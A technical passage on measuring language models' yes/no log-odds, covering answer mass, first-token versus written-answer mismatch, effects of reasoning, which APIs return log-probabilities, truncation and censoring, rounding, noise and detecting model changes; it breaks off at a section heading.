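*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a prompt for which the permitted answers get almost no probability. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including the line telling the reader to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked the model to forecast how many of 100 readers would get it right, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one example, Qwen3-4B gave "A" a probability of 1.0 after rounding, and the five permitted numbers shared a probability of about 5 in a trillion. The model was about to answer the quoted question first.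 The scoring code rescaled the five numbers' probabilities to add up to 1, so the result looked like an ordinary forecast.

Averaged over three Qwen3 models, these forecasts had an AUC of 0.49 for predicting whether the reader was right, which is no better than guessing. When the researchers started the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" and read the next token instead, the AUC rose to 0.62. On all nine models they tested, the median answer mass rose from below one half to above it. The forecasts were still poor as probabilities, scoring slightly worse on a squared-error measure than a constant forecast of 50%.

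Low mass does not always make the log-odds useless, however. The toolkit lm-polygraph includes a version of P(True), the method in which a model judges its own proposed answer. By default, it uses the logprob of "True" alone. On 500 trivia questions, "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most 5 in 100 million on each of the three Qwen3 models, because the models were about to write an option label. These are the AUCs for predicting whether the model's own answer was correct, averaged over the three:

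| What the score uses | Exam questions (MMLU) | Trivia (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob of "True" alone | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| "True" against "False", same position | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Label A against label B, after starting the reply | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The score in the middle row ranks cases exactly as the log-odds does. Subtracting the logprob of "False" removes whatever raises or lowers both words together, such as the model's tendency to write a label instead, and the remaining difference is informative. But the reading-comprehension forecasts compared their options in the same way, at similarly tiny masses, and ranked cases at chance level. Guo and colleagues treat a median mass below 0.5 as a warning sign, which can be checked without labelled data. Finding out whether the score still works requires comparing it with known outcomes.

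High mass can also mislead. With a prompt from another published evaluation method, adding a space before each of five numerical options raised their mass on Qwen3-4B from about 0.00001 to 0.99. All five options then began with the same space token, so they had the same first-token score. Before trusting a high mass, the observer must check that the answers start with different tokens.

### When the first token and the text disagree

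Even a correct token list leaves open whether the first token agrees with the text that follows. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested this on six open chat models with multiple-choice questions. They took the option letter with the highest first-token probability, let the model write out its full reply, and used a trained classifier to identify the option that the reply chose. The classifier they built for opinion questions was 99% accurate. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the two methods gave different answers. These are the results on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, when the prompt asked for a single letter:

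| Model | Mismatch rate | Accuracy from text | Accuracy from first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

For the Mistral family, the accuracies are nearly equal even though about one answer in ten differs, so comparing benchmark scores would have missed most of the disagreement.

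On 414 opinion survey questions, the mismatch rate for Llama 2 fell from 66.2% in the smallest model to 13.3% in the largest. Refusals account for much of the mismatch, though a considerable part had nothing to do with them. When the model declines to answer, the first-token method still returns a letter, because some letter always has the highest score. Llama 2 7B refused 51.4% of the opinion questions, counting both replies that declined to answer and replies that chose an option labelled "Refused". It also refused every MMLU question about moral scenarios.

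*Look at the Text*, a follow-up paper by the same group (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), identified another cause. Llama 2 always opens its reply with a space token, and Gemma 7B usually opens by repeating the word "Answer:", so the first token was the wrong one to read. Reading the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma made the token-based answers slightly more stable under changes to the prompt, but still less stable than the written answers. Mistral 7B, whose mismatch rate was only 10.2%, was about equally stable by both methods.

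These studies tested models that are now more than two years old on questions with several options, so their rates don't apply to a yes/no question put to a current model. Using yes and no as the answers also avoids a problem with arbitrary labels such as A and B that can even reverse the sign of the log-odds. But Guo and colleagues still found the basic failure in 2026 on newer models, including Qwen3-32B.

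*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of error, and answer mass detects only the first. In misalignment, the first token is not an answer, as in "I believe the answer is A", so the mass is low. In misinterpretation, the first token matches an answer but means something else, like the article "A" in "A possible answer could be C", so the mass is high even though the reading is wrong. The only way to catch misinterpretation is to let the model keep writing on a sample of items and read the output.

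### Why a one-word instruction is not enough

Telling a model to answer in one word helps. When Wang, Ma and colleagues asked models to start the answer with a single letter, rather than to select an option, the mismatch rate fell for five of the six models. In the diabetes study, the instruction seems to have worked almost perfectly.

But an instruction changes the final hidden state, and through it the token probabilities, without ruling out any token. Other text in the prompt can counteract it, as the quoted line about A, B, C or D did. Guo and colleagues put markers around the quoted question and asked the model not to answer it. On Qwen3-4B, 43 of 64 items still had an answer mass below 0.5, compared with 2 of 64 after they started the reply for the model.

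Showing the answer format with an example can bias the first token toward the example's answer. With a sample question that ended "Answer: C", the first-token method gave C for Llama 2 70B about 85% of the time, compared with 32% with the instruction to start with a letter. The written answers to the same prompt were spread more evenly over the options. In a yes/no task, a single worked example ending in "yes" could presumably raise the log-odds on every item in the same way.

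Whitespace also causes problems. The chat templates for Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B left out the final space before the reply, so the most probable next token was often a space or a line break. Adding the space fixes this, but no rewording of the instruction does.

Starting the reply for the model ("The answer is") is a stronger remedy, because the next word then almost has to be an answer. It also takes away the model's chance to refuse or qualify its answer. The log-odds then estimate which way the model leans when it has to choose. That may be what a researcher wants to know, but if the model would normally decline, it is a poor guide to what users will see, and the refusal rate should be reported with the log-odds.

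### Before and after reasoning

A one-word instruction also stops a model from reasoning before it answers. By default, many current models reason first, often for hundreds or thousands of tokens.

The first token of the reasoning is useless for measuring the answer because its probabilities reflect style. Kim and No (2026) found in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* that mathematical solutions usually start with an opener such as "First", "Let" or "To". On school-level problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the most likely opener an average probability of 0.65 and the twentieth most likely about 1 in 77,000. The model solved 87.7% of the problems when made to start with the most likely opener and 85.4% when made to start with the twentieth.

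To get a log-odds, the observer has to bring the model to a point where the answer comes next. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes a way to do this at any stage. It cuts the reasoning off after a chosen step, inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, adds a short opening for the answer, and has the model continue. Repeating this after every step gives a series of answers, starting with the one the model gives without any reasoning. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) defines the corresponding series of probability distributions. For a yes/no question Q and reasoning steps r₁, r₂ and so on, the log-odds after k steps is

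L_k = log P(yes | Q, r₁ … r_k) − log P(no | Q, r₁ … r_k)

Each stage answers a different question:

| Where the observer reads | What the number estimates |
|---|---|
| Before any reasoning (L₀) | The model's snap judgement |
| After part of the reasoning | What the model would answer if it had to stop there |
| After one complete piece of reasoning | What the model answers, given that it has written this reasoning |
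| Average probability over many pieces of reasoning | How often the model says yes when it may reason first |

How the number changes between these stages depends on the kind of model. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) tracked the probability of the final answer through the reasoning. In ordinary instruction-tuned models, it hardly changed on most tasks, which suggests that much of the reasoning justified an answer the model already favoured. In models trained on a stronger model's reasoning, it rose clearly, often sharply at the last step. Of the two full reasoning models, Qwen3-32B often showed little change, while QwQ-32B shifted noticeably even when its answer stayed the same. An answer given before reasoning can therefore be a fair approximation of the final answer in one model and a poor one in another.

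Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *System1-Arena*, measured what reasoning does to confidence on a benchmark of 78,362 yes/no, multiple-choice and rating questions. They read the probabilities of the answer labels at the start of the answer, with reasoning switched off and then with limits of up to 2,048 reasoning tokens. For Qwen3.8-27B, the results were:

| | No reasoning | Up to 2,048 tokens |
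|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.2% | 75.6% |
| Average confidence in the chosen option | 81.4% | 97.4% |
| Brier score (0 to 2, lower is better) | 0.391 | 0.430 |

The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the correct answer, so confident mistakes raise it sharply. Accuracy rose by about 5 points while confidence rose by 16, from 81.4% to 97.4%, so the gap between them doubled from 11 points to 22. On a yes/no question, those confidences correspond to log-odds with magnitudes of about 1.5 and 3.6.

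Once the model's reasoning ends with "so the patient is at high risk", it predicts the label mostly by copying that conclusion. The log-odds then measures how reliably the model repeats what it has written. Any uncertainty about whether the reasoning was sound arose earlier, when the model chose one line of argument over another, and no longer shows in the final probabilities.

Extreme values also occur without reasoning. With reasoning switched off, Gemma-4-31B gave its chosen option a probability of at least 0.999 on 87% of questions, but it was right on only 73.9%. Stopping the reasoning at 128 tokens lowered DiffusionGemma's accuracy from 69.7% to 56.3%, well below its score without any reasoning. A log-odds taken partway through the reasoning may therefore partly reflect the interruption.

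Reading next-token probabilities mid-reasoning, without forcing an answer, gives very little information. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, tried to predict whether a model would eventually solve a mathematics problem. A score combining the spread of the next-token probabilities with the length of the reasoning reached an AUC of at most 0.59, while a linear probe of the hidden states reached 0.84 after only four reasoning tokens. Part of the probe's performance came from telling easy problems from hard ones, since it scored only 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group.

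### Averaging over several pieces of reasoning

To recover the doubt that a single piece of reasoning hides, the observer can have the model reason several times from the same prompt, with sampling switched on, and read the two-way probability after each. If R stands for a complete piece of reasoning, the quantity of interest is

P(yes | Q) = sum over all R of P(R | Q) × P(yes | Q, R)

Sampling produces likely lines of reasoning more often, so the observer doesn't need to apply the weights P(R | Q) separately. The estimate is a plain average of the probabilities, and the observer can then convert that average to log-odds.

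Averaging the probabilities and then converting to log-odds gives a different result from averaging the log-odds. Suppose seven of ten samples conclude yes with a probability of 0.999, and three conclude no with the same probability. The average probability of yes is 0.70, which gives a log-odds of 0.85. The log-odds of the individual samples are 6.9 for the seven and −6.9 for the three. Their average is 2.8, which corresponds to a probability of 0.94, although the model says no in three of the ten samples. If the three negative values were −17, the average would favor no, although seven samples concluded yes.

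Ten samples give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.14 in this example, and each sample requires the model to generate a full piece of reasoning. Chen and colleagues drew one sample per question from the models that sample their answers and did not measure how much the results vary between runs, so their benchmark can't show how much averaging would reduce the overconfidence seen after reasoning.

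## What interfaces return: truncation, rounding and noise

The calculations so far assume that the observer can read the probability of every answer token. But a company's interface may return probabilities for only a short list of likely tokens, or no probabilities at all. The probabilities it does return also contain rounding errors and vary from one request to the next.

### Which models return log-probabilities

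This was the position in December 2026:

| Model and interface | Log-probabilities | Longest list per token |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models, through Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface | No | None |
| Gemini 3.X | No | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | No | None |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Apparently, with reasoning off | Unclear |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | With reasoning off | 1 to 20, depending on model and date |
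| GPT-4.1 series | Yes, in users' tests | 20 |
| Open-weight models on a hosting service | Depends on the host | Usually 20, sometimes 5 |
| Open-weight models on the observer's own hardware | Yes | Whole vocabulary |

OpenAI's newest models don't return log-probabilities (logprobs) when they reason. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the logprob settings from a request unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting, and the September entry for Astra in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms that the model doesn't support logprobs. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer "none", which implies that they return logprobs when reasoning is off. The guide doesn't cover GPT-6.2. An observer can therefore probably measure the log-odds of some smaller models when they answer without reasoning, but not those of Astra.

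Even an officially supported model may not return a usable list of alternative tokens. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers tested several GPT-5 models with reasoning off. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the logprob of the printed token, but requests for two or more alternatives caused a server error. According to a later post, GPT-5.4 had begun to return 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a different developer found that GPT-5.1 returned nine logprobs for an ordinary reply to "Hello!" but none when the reply had to follow a JSON schema (a fixed format for the output). GPT-4.1 returned logprobs even with the schema.

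Anthropic lets developers call its Claude models with software written for OpenAI's interface. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this layer ignores requests for logprobs and always leaves that field of the response empty. It also ignores logit_bias, which raises or lowers the logits of chosen tokens. Neither setting causes an error, so a script written for another provider can finish without collecting any log-probabilities.

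Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, introduced logprobs on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, with up to 20 alternatives per token. He suggested subtracting the second most likely token's logprob from the most likely token's, and sending a case to a human reviewer when the gap is small. In his example, the logprobs for a restaurant comment are −0.0214 for "Neutral" and −4.8219 for "Positive", which gives a log-odds of 4.80 between the two labels.

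Developers in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later reported that preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1 Pro had returned logprobs until the interface suddenly began rejecting requests for them. A developer posting as J_Kvt reported the same problem in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, although logprobs still worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The reply on Google's forum, which doesn't mention Gemini 4, was that this was intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models".

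Hosts of open-weight models tend to return more logprobs, but not all do. Together AI lets users request up to 20 alternatives. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of all 813 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers of open and closed models. An endpoint is one model as served by one provider. Of the 710 endpoints that answered, 164 (23%) returned logprobs. Among these, Fireworks AI and Azure returned 5 per token, xAI returned 8, and the other providers returned 20. Because the output depends on the host as well as the model, anyone planning a study should test the exact endpoint first.

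### When one answer is missing from the list

Top-k truncation removes every token except the k most likely. The removal leaves some information behind, because a token that isn't on the list can't be more likely than the last token that is. If "yes" is listed and "no" is missing, then

log-odds ≥ logprob of "yes" − smallest logprob on the list

Suppose an interface returns the top twenty tokens and "no" isn't among them. If "yes" has a logprob of −0.001 and the twentieth token has −14.0, the logprob of "no" is at most −14.0, so the log-odds of "yes" over "no" is at least −0.001 + 14.0, or about 14. The log-odds is finite because softmax gives every token a positive probability, but its exact value can't be determined from the list.

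A shorter list gives a weaker lower bound on the log-odds. If the host returned only five tokens and the fifth had a logprob of −8.5, the same answer would give a log-odds of at least 8.5. A list of five also can't hold all six variants of yes and no in the earlier example, and when a model strongly favours yes, the yes variants can push every no variant off the list.

The bound is weaker when several forms of "no" are missing. If three are missing, each could have a logprob of up to −14.0, so their total probability could be three times as high as if only one were missing. This lowers the bound by log 3, or about 1.1, to 12.9.

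The listed probabilities give a second upper limit, because the probabilities of all the unlisted tokens add up to whatever remains. If the list adds up to 0.9999 and "no" isn't on it, the probability of "no" is at most 0.0001. The observer can use whichever limit is lower.

This second limit is the only one available when an interface returns the logprob of the printed token and nothing else, as GPT-5.2 did. If "yes" has a probability p, "no" has at most 1 − p, so

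log-odds ≥ log(p / (1 − p))

For p = 0.90, the log-odds are at least 2.2. They equal this bound only if the answer mass is 1, which the observer can't check from one token. Repeating the request with sampling on may eventually return "no" and its logprob. This takes ten requests on average if "no" has a probability of 0.1, and a million if its probability is one in a million. One developer in the GPT-5.2 thread wrote that OpenAI had previously fixed top_p at 0.98 for these models. This setting restricts sampling to the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities reach 98%, so a "no" outside that set could never appear.

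If both answers are missing from the list, the log-odds could have either sign. The answer mass is then low, so the rejection rule from the procedure above should already have removed the item.

### Dropping, imputing or censoring

A dataset usually contains some exact log-odds and some bounds, and how a researcher combines them can change the result. Suppose five questions have true log-odds of 2, 5, 9, 16 and 18. The interface gives exact values for the first three but only lower bounds of 13 and 14 for the last two.

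| Treatment of the two bounds | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| True values, if they were visible | 10.0 | 9 |
| Drop both questions | 5.3 | 5 |
| Impute the bound as if it were exact | 8.6 | 9 |
| Treat the values as censored | At least 8.6 | 9 |

Dropping incomplete items is the worst of these treatments. Truncation removes the weaker answer when the model strongly favours the other one, so dropping these items makes the model look less decided than it is.

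Chauvin and colleagues impute, or fill in, a missing token's logprob with the smallest logprob in the same response. They call this conservative because the true value can't be higher. The Apple researchers used the same rule when they simulated a top-20 interface. The rule suits comparisons of one endpoint with itself over time. It works less well for comparing models or hosts, because the filled-in value depends on the length of the list and on the last token in it, which may have nothing to do with the question. Filling in an arbitrary value is worse. Setting each missing logprob to −100 raises the mean in the example to about 43, and most of that number comes from the choice of −100.

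Censoring records a value as "at least 14". Medical researchers do the same with survival times when a patient is still alive at the end of a study, because they know the patient survived at least that long. The median stays exact as long as all the bounds lie above it. The share of questions with log-odds above 10 also stays exact, because both bounds are higher than 10.

When some scores are known only as bounds, the AUC may be known only as a range. For example, if two true cases score "at least 14" and 6, and two false cases score 15 and 2, then two of the four true-false pairs are in the right order and one is in the wrong order. The order of the fourth pair, "at least 14" and 15, is unknown, so the AUC lies between 0.50 and 0.75.

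A researcher can estimate a mean by fitting a distribution to the exact values and the bounds together. Each exact value contributes its probability density to the likelihood, and each bound contributes the probability of lying beyond it, as in the Tobit model from economics. The estimate then depends on the assumed shape of the distribution in the region where the interface returns no exact values. If many values are bounds, a median reported with the percentage of censored items is easier to defend.

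Truncation has little effect on the forced-choice answer. If each answer is a single token and "yes" is listed but "no" is missing, "yes" is at least as likely as "no", so the log-odds can't be negative. Accuracy is therefore largely unaffected, but the size of the log-odds becomes uncertain.

### How logit bias once recovered the missing token

Until 2024, users could get a missing token such as "no" into the list that OpenAI's interface returned by using logit bias, which adds a number to a chosen token's logit before softmax. A large enough bias moved the token into the list, and a formula could then remove the effect of the bias.

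The derivation in Finlayson, in *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API*, starts from the odds of one token against the rest of the vocabulary. Adding b to the token's logit multiplies its exponential by e^b and leaves every other exponential alone, so the odds also grow by a factor of e^b. If p is the original probability and p′ is the one returned with the bias, then

p / (1 − p) = e^(−b) × p′ / (1 − p′)

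Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.90, "no" has 0.0001, and other tokens share the remaining 0.0999. Adding a bias of 10 to the logit of "no" raises its probability to 0.688, which is odds of 2.2 to 1. Multiplying those odds by e^(−10) removes the effect of the bias and gives odds of about 0.0001, which at this size are almost equal to the probability. The log-odds of "yes" against "no" is then log(0.90 / 0.0001), or 9.1.

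A yes/no question allows an even simpler method, which is to add the same bias to both tokens:

(logit of "yes" + b) − (logit of "no" + b) = logit of "yes" − logit of "no"

With a bias of 10 on both tokens, the probability of "yes" rises to 0.99988 and that of "no" to 0.00011. The ratio between them is still 9,000 to 1, so the log-odds is still 9.1. If the bias is large enough to put both tokens on the list, one request is enough and the observer doesn't need to correct for the bias.

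Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, wanted the probability of every token in the vocabulary, which takes many more requests. They estimated 20,000 requests for a single output, given a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an interface that returns five at a time. The basic formula was also numerically unstable. With a bias b of 100, e^b is very large and the listed probabilities add up to almost exactly 1, so subtracting them from 1 leaves mostly rounding error.

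Their stable version leaves the most likely token unbiased and uses it as a reference. In the yes/no example, the observer biases only "no". The returned log-odds is −0.9, and adding back the bias of 10 gives 9.1. The reference token takes up one place on the list, which raises the estimate for the full vocabulary from 20,000 requests to 25,000.

OpenAI ended this method in 2024 by returning log-probabilities computed before the bias is applied, so a "no" missing from the returned list stays missing. The change followed work by two teams, one of them Finlayson and colleagues, showing that such requests could expose a commercial model's hidden-state size and output layer. The bias can still change the printed answer, so an observer can search for the bias at which that answer flips, using only the text.

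### Constrained output

Some interfaces can restrict the output to a fixed set of answers. In theory this leaves the log-odds unchanged, because it divides both probabilities by the total probability of the allowed answers, which cancels when one log probability is subtracted from the other, just as the softmax sum does.

If the interface calculates logprobs after restricting the output to the permitted answers, their probabilities always add up to 1 and the answer mass is lost. An observer should therefore measure the mass on the same prompts without the restriction.

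Comparing the raw and constrained log-odds is a useful check of the code. They should differ by no more than the variation between repeated requests of the same kind. A larger gap suggests that the two versions used different prompts, token lists or positions. It is easy to read the wrong position with JSON, because the reply begins with a bracket and a field name and the answer comes several tokens later. The check is impossible if the interface returns no logprobs when a schema is in use, as happened with GPT-5.1 in the developer's test.

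### Rounding

Many open models calculate in bfloat16 (bf16), a number format that takes up 16 bits and keeps only eight significant binary digits. The gap between neighbouring bf16 values therefore grows with the size of the number:

| Size of the logit | Gap between neighbouring values |
|---|---|
| 4 to 8 | 0.03 |
| 8 to 16 | 0.06 |
| 16 to 32 | 0.125 |
| 32 to 64 | 0.25 |

If the output layer produces its logits in bf16, a logit near 20 can be 20.0 or 20.125 but nothing in between. If the exact logits are 20.05 for "yes" and 19.98 for "no", both round to 20.0, and the log-odds changes from 0.07 to 0. Logits of 20.07 and 19.93 round in opposite directions, to 20.125 and 19.875, so a log-odds of 0.14 becomes 0.25.

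Steps of this size hardly matter when the log-odds in a dataset range from −10 to 10, but they do matter when most values are close to zero. Near zero, one step of 0.125 changes the two-way probability by about 3 percentage points, many questions get the same score, and some fall exactly on the threshold between yes and no.

The three headline examples in OpenAI's 2023 guide to logprobs fit this grid. The gaps between the top token and the runner-up are 18.75, 16.0 and 4.25, all multiples of 0.125. Three values are too few to prove anything, but this pattern would be unlikely if the logits had been on a much finer grid. The gaps in Dong's Gemini illustration, 4.80 and 5.61, are not multiples of 0.125.

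Someone with the model's weights can avoid most of this error by multiplying the final hidden state by the readout direction in 32-bit arithmetic. Converting the finished logits to 32 bits does not recover the digits lost to rounding. The hidden state may also be in bf16, but its rounding errors are spread over hundreds or thousands of entries and partly cancel in the sum.

Rounding can also happen when an interface prints its result. In October 2026, OpenAI released the Decisions API, built on GPT-6 Luna for questions with a fixed set of answers. For a yes/no question, it returns an estimate of the probability that a condition is true, according to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026). This estimate need not equal the model's probability of printing "yes", so it is not necessarily a substitute for the missing log-probabilities.

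An example from Willison (2026), in *Release*, shows the problem with rounding. He submitted a picture of two pelicans with the question "Does this image contain any mammals?" and received a probability of 0.0. Converting this directly gives a log-odds of minus infinity. It is better to treat the value as censored, with an upper limit that depends on the number of decimals. If the interface rounds to one decimal, 0.0 means a log-odds below about −2.9. If it rounds to four, it means below about −9.9. Rounded probabilities are a poor measure of how strongly a model leans when it is nearly certain, but they can be good enough for sorting cases. Box, a document-storage company, uses the Decisions API to classify business documents and sends the lower-confidence ones to human reviewers.

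### Why identical requests give different numbers

Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" for two weeks in August 2025. The logprob of each possible next token fluctuated around an average. Setting the temperature to 0 would not have prevented this, because the logits themselves varied.

One cause is batching. A provider processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The order can affect the result because sums are rounded. In bf16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Hardware usually keeps more digits while it adds, which makes the real discrepancies much smaller, but they pass through every later layer of the model. The other cause that Chauvin and colleagues name is routing. Successive requests can go to different processors, which may calculate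 slightly differently.

In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's interface returned varying outputs. They treated it as choosing at random among several fixed outputs, perhaps because copies of the model were running on different hardware. They identified which copy had answered by the gap between the logprobs of the two most likely tokens. If those tokens are "yes" and "no", this gap is the log-odds or its negative, so the log-odds must also have differed between copies.

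Both logprobs should come from the same run. Suppose a third token, such as "It", gains a little probability in one run and lowers the logprobs of "yes" and "no" by 0.05 each. Subtraction cancels this change if both logprobs come from that run, but leaves an error of 0.05 if one of them comes from a different run.

### Converting noise from probabilities to log-odds

The same noise can look negligible as a probability and large as a log-odds. For a two-way probability p, a small change in the log-odds is approximately the change in p divided by p(1 − p):

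noise in log-odds ≈ noise in p / (p(1 − p))

| Two-way probability of yes | Log-odds noise if p varies by 0.001 | Noise in p if the log-odds varies by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.004 | 0.025 |
| 0.90 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 0.999 | 1.0 | 0.0001 |

The last column shows that a constant noise of 0.1 in the log-odds changes the probability far more near 0.50 than near 0.999. A researcher who plots only probabilities might conclude that the model's confident answers are more stable, even though the log-odds vary equally everywhere. A claim about how noise depends on confidence therefore needs to specify whether the noise is measured in probability or log-odds.

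The formula is an approximation for small changes and is inaccurate when p is near 0 or 1. At p = 0.999, a fall of 0.001 lowers the log-odds from 6.9 to 6.2, while a rise of 0.001 would make them infinite. In this range, it is better to calculate the log-odds for each response and measure their spread directly.

### Repeats and error bars

To estimate the noise, the observer repeats the same request and calculates the log-odds each time. Suppose five repeats give 1.9, 2.1, 2.0, 2.3 and 1.7. The mean is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 0.22. Dividing by the square root of 5 gives a standard error of 0.10, and with so few repeats the 95% interval is about 2.0 ± 0.28. The whole interval is above zero, so the sign of the log-odds is clear. If another question had the same noise but a mean of 0.1, the sign would be uncertain, and a single request could easily give the opposite answer.

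Repeating every question is usually unnecessary. If the noise is independent across 500 questions, a standard deviation of 0.22 per question adds an error of only about 0.01 to their average. Researchers can save queries by repeating a random sample of questions, reporting the typical spread, and then repeating every question whose log-odds is within two or three standard deviations of zero. Spreading the repeats over several hours or days gives a more representative estimate of the spread than sending them all at once, because it covers different server loads and probably different hardware.

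Repeating a query reduces only random error. It doesn't show how far a truncated log-odds lies beyond its bound or whether the provider has altered the model.

### When the model changes between measurements

Chauvin and colleagues use the noisy logprobs to test for such alterations. They send the letter "x" ten times on each of two dates, requesting one output token each time. For each date, they average each listed token's logprob over the ten responses. The test statistic is the average absolute difference between the two sets of means. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, they repeatedly split the 20 responses into two random groups and count how often the difference between these groups is larger than the difference between the dates.

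The method distinguished 290 deliberately altered versions of five open models from the unaltered models with an AUC of 0.915. The test prompts were processed together with random prompts from real conversations to make the noise realistic. Checking the models' answers to 100 algebra questions reached an AUC of 0.878, and comparing samples of written text reached 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks with logprobs would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for the text samples.

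The researchers then checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year, and 34 of them affected open-weight models. The 19 endpoints served by OpenAI itself showed none. The researchers had no independent record of real changes to compare with these results. They asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, and Lambda and Nebius AI replied. Both declined to give details, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly.

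A change was reported only if the average logprob difference exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level on that endpoint. A change that large could shift the log-odds by 1 or more, or not at all if the logprobs of "yes" and "no" moved by the same amount. Smaller changes would have gone unreported, even though a shift of 0.3 in the log-odds can flip the answer to a question whose log-odds is 0.2.

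A study that compares log-odds from March with log-odds from June should therefore include the same control questions in both sessions. If the log-odds for the controls change by more than they normally vary from run to run, the researcher has to repeat the March measurements before attributing any difference to the new prompts. With an open-weight model, it is safer to download one version and run it locally with the same software and number format throughout.

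## Estimating the log-odds when no log-probabilities are returned

A model that returns only text still draws each answer from its token probabilities, so an observer can estimate the log-odds by asking the same question many times. If the interface accepts a logit bias, a few calls can give a more precise estimate. The observer can also ask the model to state a probability, which takes one call but measures a different quantity.

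### Counting repeated answers

The observer sends the same prompt n times at a temperature of 1, counts the answers, and takes the logarithm of their ratio:

estimated log-odds = log(number of yes answers / number of no answers)

If 100 sampled replies contain 90 yes answers and 10 no answers, the estimated log-odds are log 9, or about 2.2. Counting words pools variants such as "Yes" and "YES", and the share of replies with neither answer estimates the probability left outside yes and no. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, also suggest falling back on repeated sampling to test whether one model derives from another when the interface returns only tokens.

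If p is the two-way probability of yes, the proportion of yes answers has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p(1 − p) converts this to log-odds, as it did for noise in the previous section:

standard error of the log-odds ≈ 1 / √(n × p(1 − p))

For p = 0.9 and n = 100, this is 0.33. The error grows quickly as the model becomes more certain, because the estimate depends on how often the rarer answer turns up:

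| Two-way probability of yes | Log-odds | Calls for a standard error of 0.25 | Chance that 100 calls give no "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 64 | Practically 0 |
| 0.90 | 2.2 | 178 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 1,616 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 16,016 | 90% |

When all the answers are yes, the ratio of yes to no answers is infinite. A common remedy is to add a small constant, often 0.5, to both counts. This smoothing works well when both answers occur, but after a unanimous result the estimate depends only on the constant and the number of calls. With a constant of 0.5, the estimated log-odds are 5.3 after one hundred yes answers and 3.0 after ten. With a constant of 1, one hundred yes answers give 4.6. The true log-odds could be 6.9 in all three cases.

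It is safer to treat a unanimous result as a bound on the log-odds, as with a token missing from a truncated list. If "no" never appears in n calls, its probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so one hundred "yes" answers imply a log-odds of at least about 3.5.

Unanimous samples can be very common. In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), Gemma 3 gave yes/no verdicts on 1,319 school maths problems, and its probability of YES was at most 0.02 or at least 0.98 on 1,270 of them. Llama 3.1 was less extreme on a harder set, with 3,039 of its 4,466 verdicts in those ranges. At a probability of 0.98, ten samples all agree 82% of the time, so many questions would get the same score.

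Taking more samples may not improve the ranking much. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) asked open models multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages, and measured confidence as the share of ten sampled answers that matched the most common one. Raising the number of samples to 40 for three models increased the AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones by at most 0.024 in the African languages.

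A higher temperature makes the rarer answer appear more often. At a temperature of 2, a log-odds of 6.9 halves to about 3.5, and the chance that 100 calls miss "no" falls from 90% to 4%. The observer then doubles the estimate to correct for the temperature, which also doubles the standard error, to about 1.2. Reaching that precision at a temperature of 1 would take about 740 calls. The correction is exact only if each answer has a single token, because temperature also changes the relative probabilities of the variants pooled into an answer. Lower temperatures increase the size of the log-odds. Grimbly sampled at 0.7, which makes the log-odds 1.43 times as large as at a temperature of 1.

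### When the sampling settings are fixed

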